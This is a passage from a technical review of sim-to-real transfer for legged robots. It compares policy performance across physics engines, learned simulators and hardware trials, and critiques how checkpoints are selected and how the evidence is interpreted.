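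**Robot model.** The clearest example comes from InstantTrack, a program that trains the G1 to imitate recorded human motion. Its developer's set-up in MuJoCo Warp ignored collisions between the robot's own body parts. Policies trained that way scored 0.87 in that set-up, on a scale where 1 is perfect imitation, but 0.75 in Lu and Chen's own engine. The drop appears to come from self-collisions rather than the change of engine, because the score was also 0.75 when the researchers stayed in MuJoCo Warp and switched self-collisions on. Simplified collision shapes accounted for only about 0.02.

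The policies had probably learned movements in which limbs pass through each other, which no real robot can do. This is a real fault, but it comes from an omission in the robot model, and switching engines would not have revealed it if self-collisions had been off in both. A later version of InstantTrack, trained with self-collisions on, levelled off at 0.89, so the task was still possible.

**Motor gains.** The motor controller that turns a commanded joint angle into a torque usually follows this formula:

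torque = K*ₚ* × (commanded angle − actual angle) − K*ᵈ* × joint speed

Suppose a knee needs 20 newton-metres to support the body. With K*ₚ* = 100, it settles 0.2 radians from the commanded angle. If someone enters 50 in the second engine, it settles 0.4 radians away, and the robot may fall because it is crouching too low.

**Control rate and timing.** A policy trained to issue 50 commands per second learns to control a body that moves for 0.02 seconds between commands. Code can also delay commands without anyone noticing. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that a published system's evaluation code supplied every joint command one step late. The error came to light only when Singh ran the original developers' trained model through independently written code.

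**Reward.** *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that supports two engines. One G1 policy earned a return of 408 for walking in the engine it was trained in, and another earned 354 in the other engine. Neither policy ever fell. The two training set-ups weighted the reward differently, so the 13% gap is not evidence about the engines. When the first policy ran in the other engine with its original reward, its return changed only from 408 to 405.

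The same configuration file may produce different tests in different physics engines. For example, UniLab's two engines support different kinds of domain randomization, and the software skips any kind that an engine cannot apply.

Using the same time step in both engines removes one difference between the set-ups, but an artifact caused by overly long steps could then appear in both. Running the second engine at several step lengths would be safer.

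### Failures between simulators

*PolySim* reports the most detailed set of failures. The researchers trained G1 policies to imitate 14 motions of varying difficulty, then tested each policy in four simulators. A trial failed if the average position error of the body parts exceeded half a metre at any moment. The table shows the success rates.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
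|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Success in the training simulator barely predicted success in other simulators. All three kinds of policy had near-perfect success rates in the simulator they were trained in, but their success rates in MuJoCo ranged from 4% to 50%. The failures in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis were avoidable, since policies trained in those simulators could do the task there. No policy was trained in MuJoCo, so we can't check whether the failures there were avoidable too. Some may have occurred because the set-up made the motions harder to perform.

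The 32% figure is less clear evidence about contact physics than it seems. According to Jia and colleagues, Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab, a training framework built on Isaac Sim, both use PhysX. If the tests in Isaac Sim used it too, the policy's success rate fell by two thirds between two programs with the same engine. Different versions or default settings of PhysX, or a mismatch in the set-up, might explain the drop.

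The policies had also trained without domain randomization, so they may have been fragile, meaning too closely adjusted to one version of the physics. The table doesn't show whether they were fragile in this way or were gaining reward from an error in the engine.

Training in several simulators helped. A policy trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded 40% of the time in Isaac Gym, compared with 14% and 4% for policies trained in only one of them. A policy trained in all three simulators succeeded about 56% of the time in MuJoCo. The 52.8% improvement over Isaac Sim alone, mentioned earlier, is therefore a gain in percentage points over a very low success rate. The gain over Isaac Gym alone was only 6.4 points.

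### Swaps that succeed

Jia and colleagues took policies trained in two physics engines, MotrixSim and a version of MuJoCo that runs many simulations at once, and ran each policy in the other engine. They tested one trained policy per engine and task, with 100 episodes for each combination. An episode counts as a success if it doesn't end early, and the position error is the average distance between the robot's joints and the reference motion.

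| Task | Trained in | Success, same engine | Success, other engine | Position error, same engine | Position error, other engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Walking | MuJoCo | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.2 cm | 2.2 cm |
| Dance | MuJoCo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 0.92 | 5.2 cm | 5.7 cm |
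| Shuttle run | MuJoCo | 0.97 | 0.91 | 5.2 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 cm | 6.0 cm |
| Wall flip | MuJoCo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.3 cm | 6.2 cm |

Walking on flat ground transferred with almost no loss. The shuttle run, which involves sprinting and turning, succeeded 8 fewer times per 100 when transferred in one direction and 6 fewer in the other. The loss of 8 is unlikely to be chance, but the loss of 6 could be. The wall flip always succeeded, yet its position error grew by 33% and 44%. Success rates can therefore miss a difference between engines that a finer measure detects, and an easy task may not show any difference.

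In *GLoRI*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) moved a G1 controller for carrying and picking up objects from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. Its completion rate was 100% in Isaac Gym, but in MuJoCo it was 97.0% for motions used in training and 93.9% for new ones. *GLoRI* defines this rate as the percentage of the reference motion completed before the episode ends. However, the MuJoCo figures match 32 and 31 motions out of 33, so they may instead count completed motions. Errors in the position of the robot's root, the base of its body, rose from 1.5 to about 3 cm.

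Several of the same researchers worked on *PolySim* and on Xu and colleagues' project, and both projects used the same robot and the same two simulators. Yet a policy trained in Isaac Gym succeeded 50% of the time in MuJoCo in *PolySim* and 97% of the time in Xu and colleagues' project. Xu and colleagues had varied gravity, friction, mass and motor strength during training and pushed the robot, which probably helped. They also used different motions and failure rules, and their controller received continuous feedback on the robot's position in the room. The result of switching engines therefore depends at least as much on the policy's training and the task as on the two engines.

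Some successful engine swaps are even less informative. Lu and Chen trained policies in their own engine, which they had built to compute the same dynamics as MuJoCo, and the policies scored 0.930 both there and in MuJoCo Warp. The match is good evidence that their program is correct, but it does not show that the policies would work under a different contact model.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its score in the second engine

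Engine swaps can also test whether the training reward identifies the best version of a policy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, trained a G1 in Isaac Sim to balance on one leg. A training run saves hundreds of copies of the policy, called checkpoints. They tested every checkpoint in MuJoCo with sensor noise and counted how often the robot balanced without falling, hopping or putting the raised foot down.

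Training reward soon levelled off, while success in MuJoCo varied widely between neighboring checkpoints and was "essentially uncorrelated" with reward. The best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. It held a clean stance on 89 of 90 motions in a test without noise and about 62% with noise.

Keeping the checkpoint with the highest reward would have been a worse choice. The engine may not be the reason, because the comparison also added noise and changed the measure from a reward with many terms to a strict count of clean stances. Scoring clean stances in Isaac Sim under the same noise would show how much of the mismatch comes from the engine. A low correlation is also unsurprising when all the rewards are nearly equal, as in the earlier example of converged policies.

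The researchers chose the checkpoint using one set of motions and reported results on another, so they could not have picked a policy because it happened to suit the test motions. But they used MuJoCo for both steps. When researchers select policies by their success in a second engine, testing in that engine is no longer an independent check, and they need a third engine for that.

### Policies trained inside a learned simulator

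The strongest evidence of exploitation comes from a learned simulator rather than a physics engine. The Robotic World Model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the four-legged ANYmal D robot from its recent states and joint commands, and a policy can train entirely on these predictions. Singh rebuilt the network, trained it on the 200 seconds of simulated walking that its developers had released, then trained policies in the resulting simulators.

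The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes run in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that MuJoCo model, so the mismatch was not just the result of a bad model.

The recording contained no falls, so the network had none to learn from. During training, the policies moved into states far from the recorded ones, where the network's errors made them look better than they were. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

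More accurate predictions did not solve the problem. Singh fine-tuned copies of the developers' released network on data from the MuJoCo model and tested 18 of them. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original network, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. The original network produced policies that walked, but they fell in 31% to 45% of episodes.

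Singh learned more from the opposite swap, which ran the developers' trusted policy inside each learned simulator and measured how well it followed its speed commands. This test ranked 19 simulators in nearly the same order as ranking them by how well the policies trained in them walked, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The test may partly measure how far each simulator had moved from the original network, since all 19 started as copies of it.

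Conventional engines are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because their equations apply to falls as well as to walking. The study also covered only one robot and one gait, and used no hardware. But it shows that a policy can score almost perfectly on avoiding falls in its training simulator and be unable to stay upright in another.

### Whether one successful swap rules out overfitting

Success in one other physics engine is not enough to show that a policy transfers across simulators in general. Researchers often present such a result as evidence that the policy has not overfitted to its training simulator. Xu and colleagues, for instance, used a single pair of simulators and describe their results as showing "robust direct transfer across simulation platforms".

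*PolySim* provides a counterexample in an extra test on one motion. A policy trained in Isaac Gym with domain randomization succeeded every time in Genesis but only 10% of the time in MuJoCo. A policy trained in both Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim had the same success rates. Anyone who tested these policies only in Genesis would have concluded that they were not overfitted.

The engines compared here also share assumptions. They usually simulate a robot as rigid parts connected by ideal joints, and researchers normally copy the same simplified motor model into both. If the simulated motors respond faster than real ones, as they probably did for Raffin and colleagues' elastic quadruped, a policy that relies on the faster response will still work in the second engine. Training in several simulators can't correct an error they all share either. *PolySim* includes a proof that a mixture of simulators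 can be closer to reality than any single one, but the proof assumes that the real robot's behavior is closer to some mixture than to any single simulator.

Success in a second physics engine is stronger evidence of a sound gait when the engines differ more. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a gait depends on an artifact of the first engine, and that a sound gait passes in the second engine 90% of the time. If the engines are so different that an artifact-dependent gait passes only 20% of the time, a success lowers the chance of dependence from 30% to about 9%. If they are so similar that such a gait passes 80% of the time, a success lowers it only to about 28%. Researchers should therefore report how the engines differ as well as that the policy passed.

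A policy trained with varied masses, friction and motor strength may do well in a second engine because it can handle many kinds of change. Such a policy is less overfitted, but its success is not evidence that a policy with a high return from ordinary training, with fixed physics, would also do well there.

Engine swaps are still worth doing. They cost far less than robot trials, so many teams use them before deployment. Success in an engine with a different contact model makes it less likely that the policy relies on a quirk of the first engine. Testing several engines, matching the set-ups carefully, and reporting position errors as well as success rates would make the evidence more convincing.

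### The Gym tasks

None of these swaps used Hopper, HalfCheetah or Gym's other bodies, so they do not test Recht's claim that high scores on those tasks mainly reflect MuJoCo's approximations. *PhySA*'s failed transfer to Isaac does not test it either, because the researchers retrained their policies there. Reda and colleagues used versions of the Gym tasks, but they both trained and tested their policies in Bullet.

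A suitable test would run the fastest Walker2d policies from Mania and colleagues' random search, which average more than 10 m/s, in a second engine with the body and its very strong motors copied exactly. Researchers would also train new policies there for comparison. If the old policies kept their speed, it would more likely come from the motors than from a MuJoCo artifact. If the old policies fell over but the new ones ran just as fast, the old ones would probably be fragile. If no policy could reach that speed in the second engine, and the old policies also slowed down in MuJoCo with a shorter time step, Recht's claim would have much stronger support.

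## Comparing simulated scores with scores on real robots

Tests on a real robot can expose errors that a second physics engine would miss because both engines share them. In a matched trial, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on hardware, score them in the same way and compare the results. Robot time is expensive, so the studies below test only 3 to 25 policies each.

### Evolutionary robotics and the reality gap

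Researchers in evolutionary robotics faced this problem long before deep reinforcement learning. They breed controllers by artificial selection, usually in simulation, and the selected controllers often fail on real robots. According to Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi and colleagues were arguably the first to transfer a controller from simulation to a real robot, in 1995, by adding random noise to the simulated sensors and motors during learning. Two years later, Jakobi went much further, claiming that controllers that evolve to be "reliably fit" in a simulation will transfer, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. The idea is to mask the simulation's errors with noise so that no controller can come to depend on them.

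Mouret, Koos and Doncieux object in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary or by how much. Jakobi's approach had some success with a six-legged robot, but they think it is hard to know how to add noise when evolving gaits. Engineers who use domain randomization today have to make the same choice.

In 2010, the same three researchers had proposed that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on badly simulated effects. They tested this with a small four-legged robot with eight motors, which they simulated in the Bullet engine. Two numbers between 0 and 1, *p*₁ and *p*₂, define the whole controller:

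motor angle = 75° × (±*p*₁ − *p*₂ × sin(2π*t* − φ))

Here *p*₁ sets the posture around which the legs swing, *p*₂ sets the size of the swing, and φ staggers the movements of the upper and lower parts of each leg. The score is the distance covered in ten seconds.

Over ten runs, the controllers that did best in simulation covered an average of 1,294 mm there and 411 mm on the robot. They kept about a third of their simulated distance, a larger share than SAC kept on the elastic quadruped but a smaller one than the oscillators kept. Their simulated scores were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 55 mm, but some walked much farther than others on the robot, where the standard deviation was 425 mm.

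Because the controllers had only two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could map almost all of them. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had only one important peak, which overlapped with a small part of one simulated peak. In another region, controllers scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. The researchers attribute these differences to contact models that handle slipping poorly and to unstable gaits in which small errors grow.

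The maps support the 2010 proposal for this robot, since an optimizer that maximizes only simulated distance can easily end up in the badly simulated region. They also show that the simulator was useful outside that region, where many controllers covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the real robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

### Searching for gaits that transfer

Mouret and colleagues' remedy, the transferability approach, teaches the optimizer where the simulator can be trusted. It works as follows:

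1. Run a few controllers on the robot and measure how far each one's path differs from its simulated path.
2. Use these results to predict the difference for untested controllers, based on how similar their simulated behavior is. The measures of behavior are distance covered, average body height and final heading.
3. Evolve controllers toward two goals, a long simulated distance and a small predicted difference.
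4. Every 20 generations, run the controller that is most unlike the others on the robot and update the predictions.

Finally, the researchers choose the controller with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted agreement passes a threshold. Agreement alone doesn't show that a gait is good, because a robot that stands still would match its simulation almost perfectly.

One could instead use the robot trials to predict directly how far the real robot will travel. Mouret and colleagues argue that this amounts to building a new simulator from a few trials. Predicting where the existing simulator fails may need only a simple rule, such as distrusting results that involve very fast leg movements or bodies that bounce high off the ground.

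With about ten robot trials per run, the approach found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. On the robot, they went significantly farther than gaits from any alternative, including optimizing directly on the robot with 20 trials, but they fell short of the best possible distance, about 1,500 mm in both settings. The task was easy, with two parameters and many good solutions, so ten trials would probably not be enough for a neural network policy. According to *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), researchers later applied the approach to humanoid walking and to a six-legged robot recovering from damage.

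### A physical version of Gym's Ant

The Open Ant is the closest thing to a hardware test of a Gym task. Lupu and colleagues designed it to resemble Gym's Ant and built a matching simulation in MuJoCo. The policy commands joint positions instead of torques and receives 24 numbers instead of 105. It is rewarded only for progress in a target direction, with no survival bonus. The target direction changes when the robot leaves a circle 60 cm across, so that the robot walks back and forth. The score is an average speed.

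The researchers trained 2,304 policies with SAC under various settings, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, without domain randomization. They picked ten with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 cm/s and 23 cm/s, the highest speed they had seen. Each ran on the robot for ten minutes without further training or any intervention. The paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports ten policies but labels them 1 to 11, and an appendix reports 11 picked from 6,912. The settings listed in that appendix allow only 384 combinations.

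All the policies walked in the right direction, but the fastest one in simulation came sixth on the robot. Lupu and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to find the best policy among many trained in simulation.

Despite this result, the two rankings may still have agreed fairly well overall. If the other nine policies had kept their order, the rank correlation would be 0.82. Some of the reordering may come from the test itself, because the robot trails cables for power and data, and some of the slower policies often got tangled in them. Each policy seems to have had a single run, so it is unclear how much the order would change in a repeat test.

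The project's earlier experiments are more relevant to Recht's suspicion that high scores reflect MuJoCo's approximations. Policies in those experiments earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the feet, which moved the simulated robot forward but did not work on the real one. To find the cause, the researchers sent fast, shaking commands to the simulated joints and checked whether the body slid along the floor. They then adjusted the softness and damping of MuJoCo's contacts until the sliding stopped. They also added a lag to the simulated motors to reduce jerky motion.

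This is a clear artifact of the engine that the Gym tasks use, and it appeared on a body modelled on one of theirs. It does not show that high-scoring policies for Gym's own Ant do the same, because the body's weight, the type of motor command and the contact settings all differ. Changing two settings removed the problem, so the choice of settings was partly to blame. Researchers could easily repeat the check on the Gym bodies by shaking the joints and measuring any drift.

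Training on the robot itself avoids simulator artifacts because real physics determines the reward. In five trials, a robot using a simple algorithm to choose among eight preset leg movements learned to walk at 2 to 4 cm/s in about an hour.

### Choosing between converged humanoid policies

In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) investigated which checkpoint to put on a robot once the training reward has levelled off. They say engineers usually choose by trial and error. They trained policies for the Unitree G1 in Isaac Gym, using published code and two seeds, and tested 13 late checkpoints in MuJoCo and on the real robot while it stepped in place.

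The robot cannot accurately measure the position and speed of its pelvis, so the researchers left the terms that depend on them out of the score. The remaining terms reward keeping the torso upright and steady, keeping joint angles and speeds moderate, and not falling. The table shows how well different measures predicted the ranking of the 13 policies on the robot.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the robot |
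|---|---|
| Reward during training | negative |
| Score in MuJoCo, no disturbance | below 0.25 |
| Score in MuJoCo with a trained adversary pushing the robot | below 0.25 |
| Khor and Weng's worst-case estimate, best setting | 0.55 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would therefore have been no better than guessing. Training reward was a similarly poor guide to success in a second engine for Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints. However, with only 13 policies, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.35 to 0.70.

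Five other checkpoints had to cross an uneven floor of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulation replaced these objects with forces of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet. The simulated and real rankings matched perfectly on the same score as before, but the correlation was −0.3 on a narrower score that counted only how upright and steady the torso was.

Two rankings of five policies would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 times, so the perfect result is hard to dismiss as chance, whereas the correlation of −0.3 could easily be. Both comparisons used the same policies and the same simulator, so a simulator may rank policies well by one score and badly by another. Researchers should therefore report the agreement for the score they intend to use.

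### The worst-case estimate and its proof

Khor and Weng's own method replaces the average simulated reward with a more pessimistic figure. It records the states that a policy visits in simulation, gives more weight to the states with low reward, and recalculates the average. Let *q*(*s*) be the share of time the policy spends in state *s*, and ψ(*s*) the reward there. The method looks for new weights ρ(*s*), each between 0 and 1, that make

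sum of ψ(*s*) × ρ(*s*)

as small as possible, provided that the weights add up to 1 and

sum of [ρ(*s*)² ÷ *q*(*s*) − ρ(*s*)] ≤ *k*

The number *k* limits how far the new weights can move from the simulated ones. If *k* is small enough that no weight has to fall to zero, the answer has a simple form:

worst-case score = average reward − √*k* × standard deviation of the reward

The method therefore penalizes policies whose reward fluctuates. Suppose policy A has an average reward of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and policy B has an average of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With *k* = 0.25, their worst-case scores are 0.85 and 0.90, so B ranks higher despite its lower average.

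Khor and Weng present a proof that this ranking is always at least as likely to be correct as a ranking by average simulated reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. The new weights reduce the variance of the reward.
2. The error of an estimate is at most a constant times the square root of its variance, so the worst-case estimate has the smaller error.
3. Smaller errors make the correct order more likely.

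Step 2 is invalid because a smaller upper limit on an error does not imply a smaller error. If one estimate can be off by at most 10 and another by at most 5, the actual errors could still be 1 and 4. A perfect simulator is a counterexample to the whole theorem, because its average reward has no error, while the worst-case score is too low by design. If the figures for A and B came from such a simulator, the worst-case scores would put B first even though the averages correctly put A first.

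Step 1 can also fail. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 except during falls, which take up 1% of its time and earn 0. With *k* = 2.5, the new weights raise the share of falls to about 17%, and the variance of the reward becomes 14 times as large.

The method could still be a useful rule of thumb. A policy whose reward fluctuates in simulation may be close to falling, and small differences between the simulator and the robot could make it fall. But the evidence for this is weak. The correlation of 0.55 is the best result over a range of values for *k*, and the researchers could identify the best value only by comparing the estimates with the robot's results. Even with *k* fixed in advance, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in 20.

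In the disturbed test with the narrower score, the method raised the correlation from −0.3 to 0.3 with data from the undisturbed simulation, and to as much as 0.9 with data from the disturbed simulation. These changes are large, but each correlation is based on the order of only five policies. Khor and Weng acknowledge that choosing *k* is difficult, and that the reweighted states are not necessarily closer to those of the real robot. It would be fairer to choose *k* using one group of policies and report the correlation for another.

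### Strong agreement on a powered prosthesis

Simulated and real scores agreed much better in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (Le, Posh and colleagues, 2026). The study involved three people who had lost a leg above the knee and used a motorized prosthetic knee and ankle. Each joint behaves like a spring with adjustable stiffness, damping and rest angle. The learning algorithm TD3 tuned 24 coefficients that determine how these properties change while the foot is on the ground.

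A person's response to a new controller is hard to predict, so the researchers avoided simulating the person. Their MuJoCo simulation replays the hip movement from three minutes of the participant's walking. It also replays the measured ground forces, with a correction that keeps the foot at the right angle, and computes only the movement of the knee and ankle.

Each participant then tried 25 controllers on a treadmill at 0.8 m/s. The score mainly measured how closely the joint angles and torques matched those of people without an amputation.

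| Participant | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Simulated rank of the best controller on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 4 |

The best controllers improved the return by 42% to 59% over the standard controller. Training directly on the participants instead left the return lower than at the start for all three, and one session ended early because the participant was uncomfortable.

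Le and colleagues say that the best controller on hardware was among the top five of more than 5,000 simulated candidates. But they tested only 25 of those candidates on hardware for each participant, so an untested one might have been better.

The researchers also chose the 25 controllers to cover a wide range of quality. About 15 came from late in training, when the simulated score had levelled off, and the rest came from earlier, weaker stages. For the third participant, the hardware returns ranged from −4.3 down to −33.7 or lower. Even a fairly crude simulator could distinguish controllers that differ this much.

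### Whether the spread of skill explains the disagreement

Simulated and real scores correlated weakly among Khor and Weng's converged policies and strongly among Le and colleagues' mixture of weak and strong policies. The earlier calculation for converged policies predicts this difference even if both simulators are equally accurate.

For the first prosthesis user, the Pearson correlation over all 25 controllers was 0.965. By the same formula, if the true quality of the 15 late controllers varied a fifth as much as that of the whole set, the correlation among them would be about 0.59. If it varied a tenth as much, the correlation would be about 0.35, which is within the range of uncertainty around Khor and Weng's results. The published correlations cover all 25 controllers together, so they can't be used to tell which estimate is closer.

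The simulated ranks of the controllers that did best on hardware suggest that the simulation still gave some information about the 15 late controllers. If it had ranked those controllers at random, the best one on hardware would have been in the top five in simulation for all three participants only about one time in 27. This assumes that the late controllers held the top 15 places in simulation, which the selection method makes likely.

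The spread of skill cannot be the whole explanation, because the two simulations also compute different things. The G1 simulation has to compute the contact between the feet and the floor, whereas the prosthesis simulation takes the ground forces from recordings and so avoids the part of the physics that Mouret and colleagues blamed for their robot's failures. Muratore and colleagues describe a study that compared five physics engines with motion-capture recordings of a real robot. In that study, the engines were accurate for the robot's own movement but less accurate for dynamic contact with objects.

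The results for Khor and Weng's five disturbed policies are also hard to explain by spread alone, because the correlation changed from 1.0 to −0.3 when the researchers changed the score. The policies may have differed widely on the broader score and hardly at all on the narrower one, but the published correlations are not enough to confirm this.

Matched studies of robot arms provide more evidence, although their tasks involve handling objects rather than walking:

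- *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network as the simulator. For eight policies on a public leaderboard of real-robot results, it reports a rank correlation of 0.97. Agreement improved as the number of trials increased, which suggests that low correlations in small studies partly reflect noisy measurements.
- *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, although three policies would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. In all but one case, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points too low.
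- *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) followed policies through training. On one packing task, success peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen considerably by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. For comparison, a simulation in Isaac Lab had a Pearson correlation with reality of only 0.24 for routing a rope and 0.65 for pushing a block.

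The Isaac Lab figures suggest that the quality of the simulation matters even when some of the policies are only half-trained. But a rope is much harder to simulate than a rigid leg, so these figures may be weak evidence about walking.

A low correlation between simulated and real performance seems to be weak evidence of exploitation, because the correlation depends so much on the spread of skill and the number of trials. Muratore and colleagues describe a measure from robot navigation, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between the two, and they interpret a value near 0 as a sign that the policies exploited the simulator. The Open Ant's jittering is better evidence of exploitation because researchers traced it to the contact settings.

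A study of a single robot could separate these explanations by testing both converged and half-trained policies, repeating each trial, and reporting the correlation for each group. It would need about 60 converged policies to distinguish a measured correlation of 0.25 from zero. At ten minutes per policy, as on the Open Ant, testing each of them once would take about ten hours of walking.

It seems sensible to use simulated scores to discard weak policies and then test several of the best on the robot. For every participant in Le and colleagues' study, the controller that performed best in real tests was among the five of 25 with the highest simulated scores, but it was never the top scorer.

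## What working legged robots show about training in simulation

Many policies trained only in simulation now control real legged robots well, even though simulated scores often predict performance on hardware poorly. These robots are the strongest evidence for training in simulation. However, the projects that trained these policies rarely use a plain benchmark task, so the changes they made to it matter as much as their results.

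### Four-legged robots, 2018 to 2022

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used PyBullet to train policies for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Their reward, distance covered minus a small energy penalty, was about as simple as Gym's. With PyBullet's standard motor model, the policy learned a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. After they simulated the motors and delays more accurately, the policy learned a gallop that reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. The learned gallop used 35% less power than one experts had tuned by hand, at nearly the same speed.

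Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, moved on to the 32 kg ANYmal, whose joints contain springs that make its motors hard to model. Under their policy, the robot ran at 1.5 m/s, compared with 1.58 m/s in simulation and its previous record of 1.2 m/s. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions they tried, including one almost upside down.

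*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) tested ANYmal outdoors with a policy that relied only on measurements of the joints and the body's motion, with no camera. The policy had trained in simulation entirely on rigid ground, yet it crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load that the simulation never included. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, it controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

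*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a map of the terrain's height, built from depth cameras or a laser scanner. The robot reached 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice the speed of the policy without a map, and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. It also completed a 2.2 km Alpine hike with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes. It never fell, and stopped only because a shoe came off and its batteries needed replacing.

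These policies are competent over a wide range of conditions, including some that were absent from training. Lee and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence of this, because their simulator could not represent mud or snow. The records still leave the fall rate uncertain. Robots that fell at random an average of 0.75 times an hour would have about a 5% chance of going four hours without a fall. Shi and colleagues also used combinations of small disturbances to topple an ANYmal controller that had a good record in the same competition.

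### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Two-legged robots are harder to balance, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) still describes transfer to hardware as unreliable. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better results. The Booster T1 humanoid walked at up to 1 m/s and ran at up to 2 m/s, including over gravel and a speed bump. It also stayed upright when hit by a 10 kg ball released from 1.3 metres up. The paper estimates the push at up to 50 newton-seconds, roughly the ball's entire momentum after such a drop.

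The paper reports the speeds the operators commanded but gives no fall rate, so the T1's reliability is harder to judge than ANYmal's on its hike.

The researchers' procedure is much longer than training on a benchmark:

1. Collect recordings of human and simulated robot movement, fit them to the T1's body, and discard any that the robot could not perform.
2. Measure how much torque the real motors deliver at each speed, and put those limits into the simulator.
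3. Train with PPO on 4,096 simulated robots at once. The reward combines following speed commands, a set of penalties, and a second network's score for how closely the movement resembles the recordings.
4. Run the finished policy in MuJoCo and then in Webots, another simulator.
5. Run it on the robot, and use any failures to revise the recordings, the simulator or the training conditions.

The training task itself also differs from Gym's Humanoid:

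| | Gym's Humanoid | Booster Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's output | joint torques | target joint angles |
| Reward for movement | rises with forward speed, without limit | highest when speed matches the command |
| Penalty for abrupt commands | none | yes |
| Penalty for sliding feet | none | yes |
| Motor limits | fixed torque limit | measured torque and speed limits |
| Friction and mass | fixed | varied during training |
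| Pushes | none | sudden horizontal pushes |

### Motor models and delay

A simple simulator delivers whatever torque the policy requests, immediately. A real electric motor generates a voltage that opposes its own motion, so it has less torque available the faster it turns. Tan and colleagues started from the textbook equations, in which K and R are constants of the motor:

current = (applied voltage − K × motor speed) ÷ R

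torque = K × current

In real motors, torque levels off at high currents, so they replaced the second equation with a curve that also levels off. They also measured a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds in the robot's control loop and delayed the simulated policy's sensor readings by the same amount.

To test these changes, they trained 100 controllers in each of three set-ups and picked the three from each with the highest simulated return. All nine did well in simulation. On the robot, those from the plain simulator performed poorly, whether or not training had included random pushes, while those from the improved simulator did about as well as in simulation. Controllers trained without the motor model or without the delay did not work on the robot.

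Hwangbo and colleagues could not write accurate equations for ANYmal's motors, so they trained a small neural network to predict the torque at each joint. They collected the training data by moving the robot's legs for less than four minutes and recording the torques. The network's inputs are the joint's speed and the gap between its actual and commanded angles, each taken at the current moment and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. On data from walking and running, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumed ideal motors.

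They then repeated the training with ideal motors, and again with a conventional motor model that they had tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The legs shook violently, probably because the simulations did not represent the delays properly. Bao and colleagues explain more generally that real motors smooth and delay commands, so training with ideal ones encourages policies that are too aggressive. This probably happened with Raffin and colleagues' elastic quadruped.

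### Position targets and penalties

ANYmal's policy outputs a target angle for each joint instead of a torque. With an untrained policy of this kind, the robot roughly stands still, whereas with one that outputs torques it mostly falls over, so target angles make early training easier. Hwangbo and colleagues' hardware comparisons all used target angles, so they do not show how much this choice helps a policy transfer from simulation to the robot.

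There is better evidence about penalties, and some of it involves a simulated body used in the benchmarks. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that rewarding MuJoCo's humanoid for moving forward often produces policies that switch the joints back and forth at high frequency, so that the body glides. They consider such policies certain to fail on real robots. This supports Recht's suspicion about the benchmarks, but it is a judgment in a survey, and they did not count how many policies do this or test what makes the body glide.

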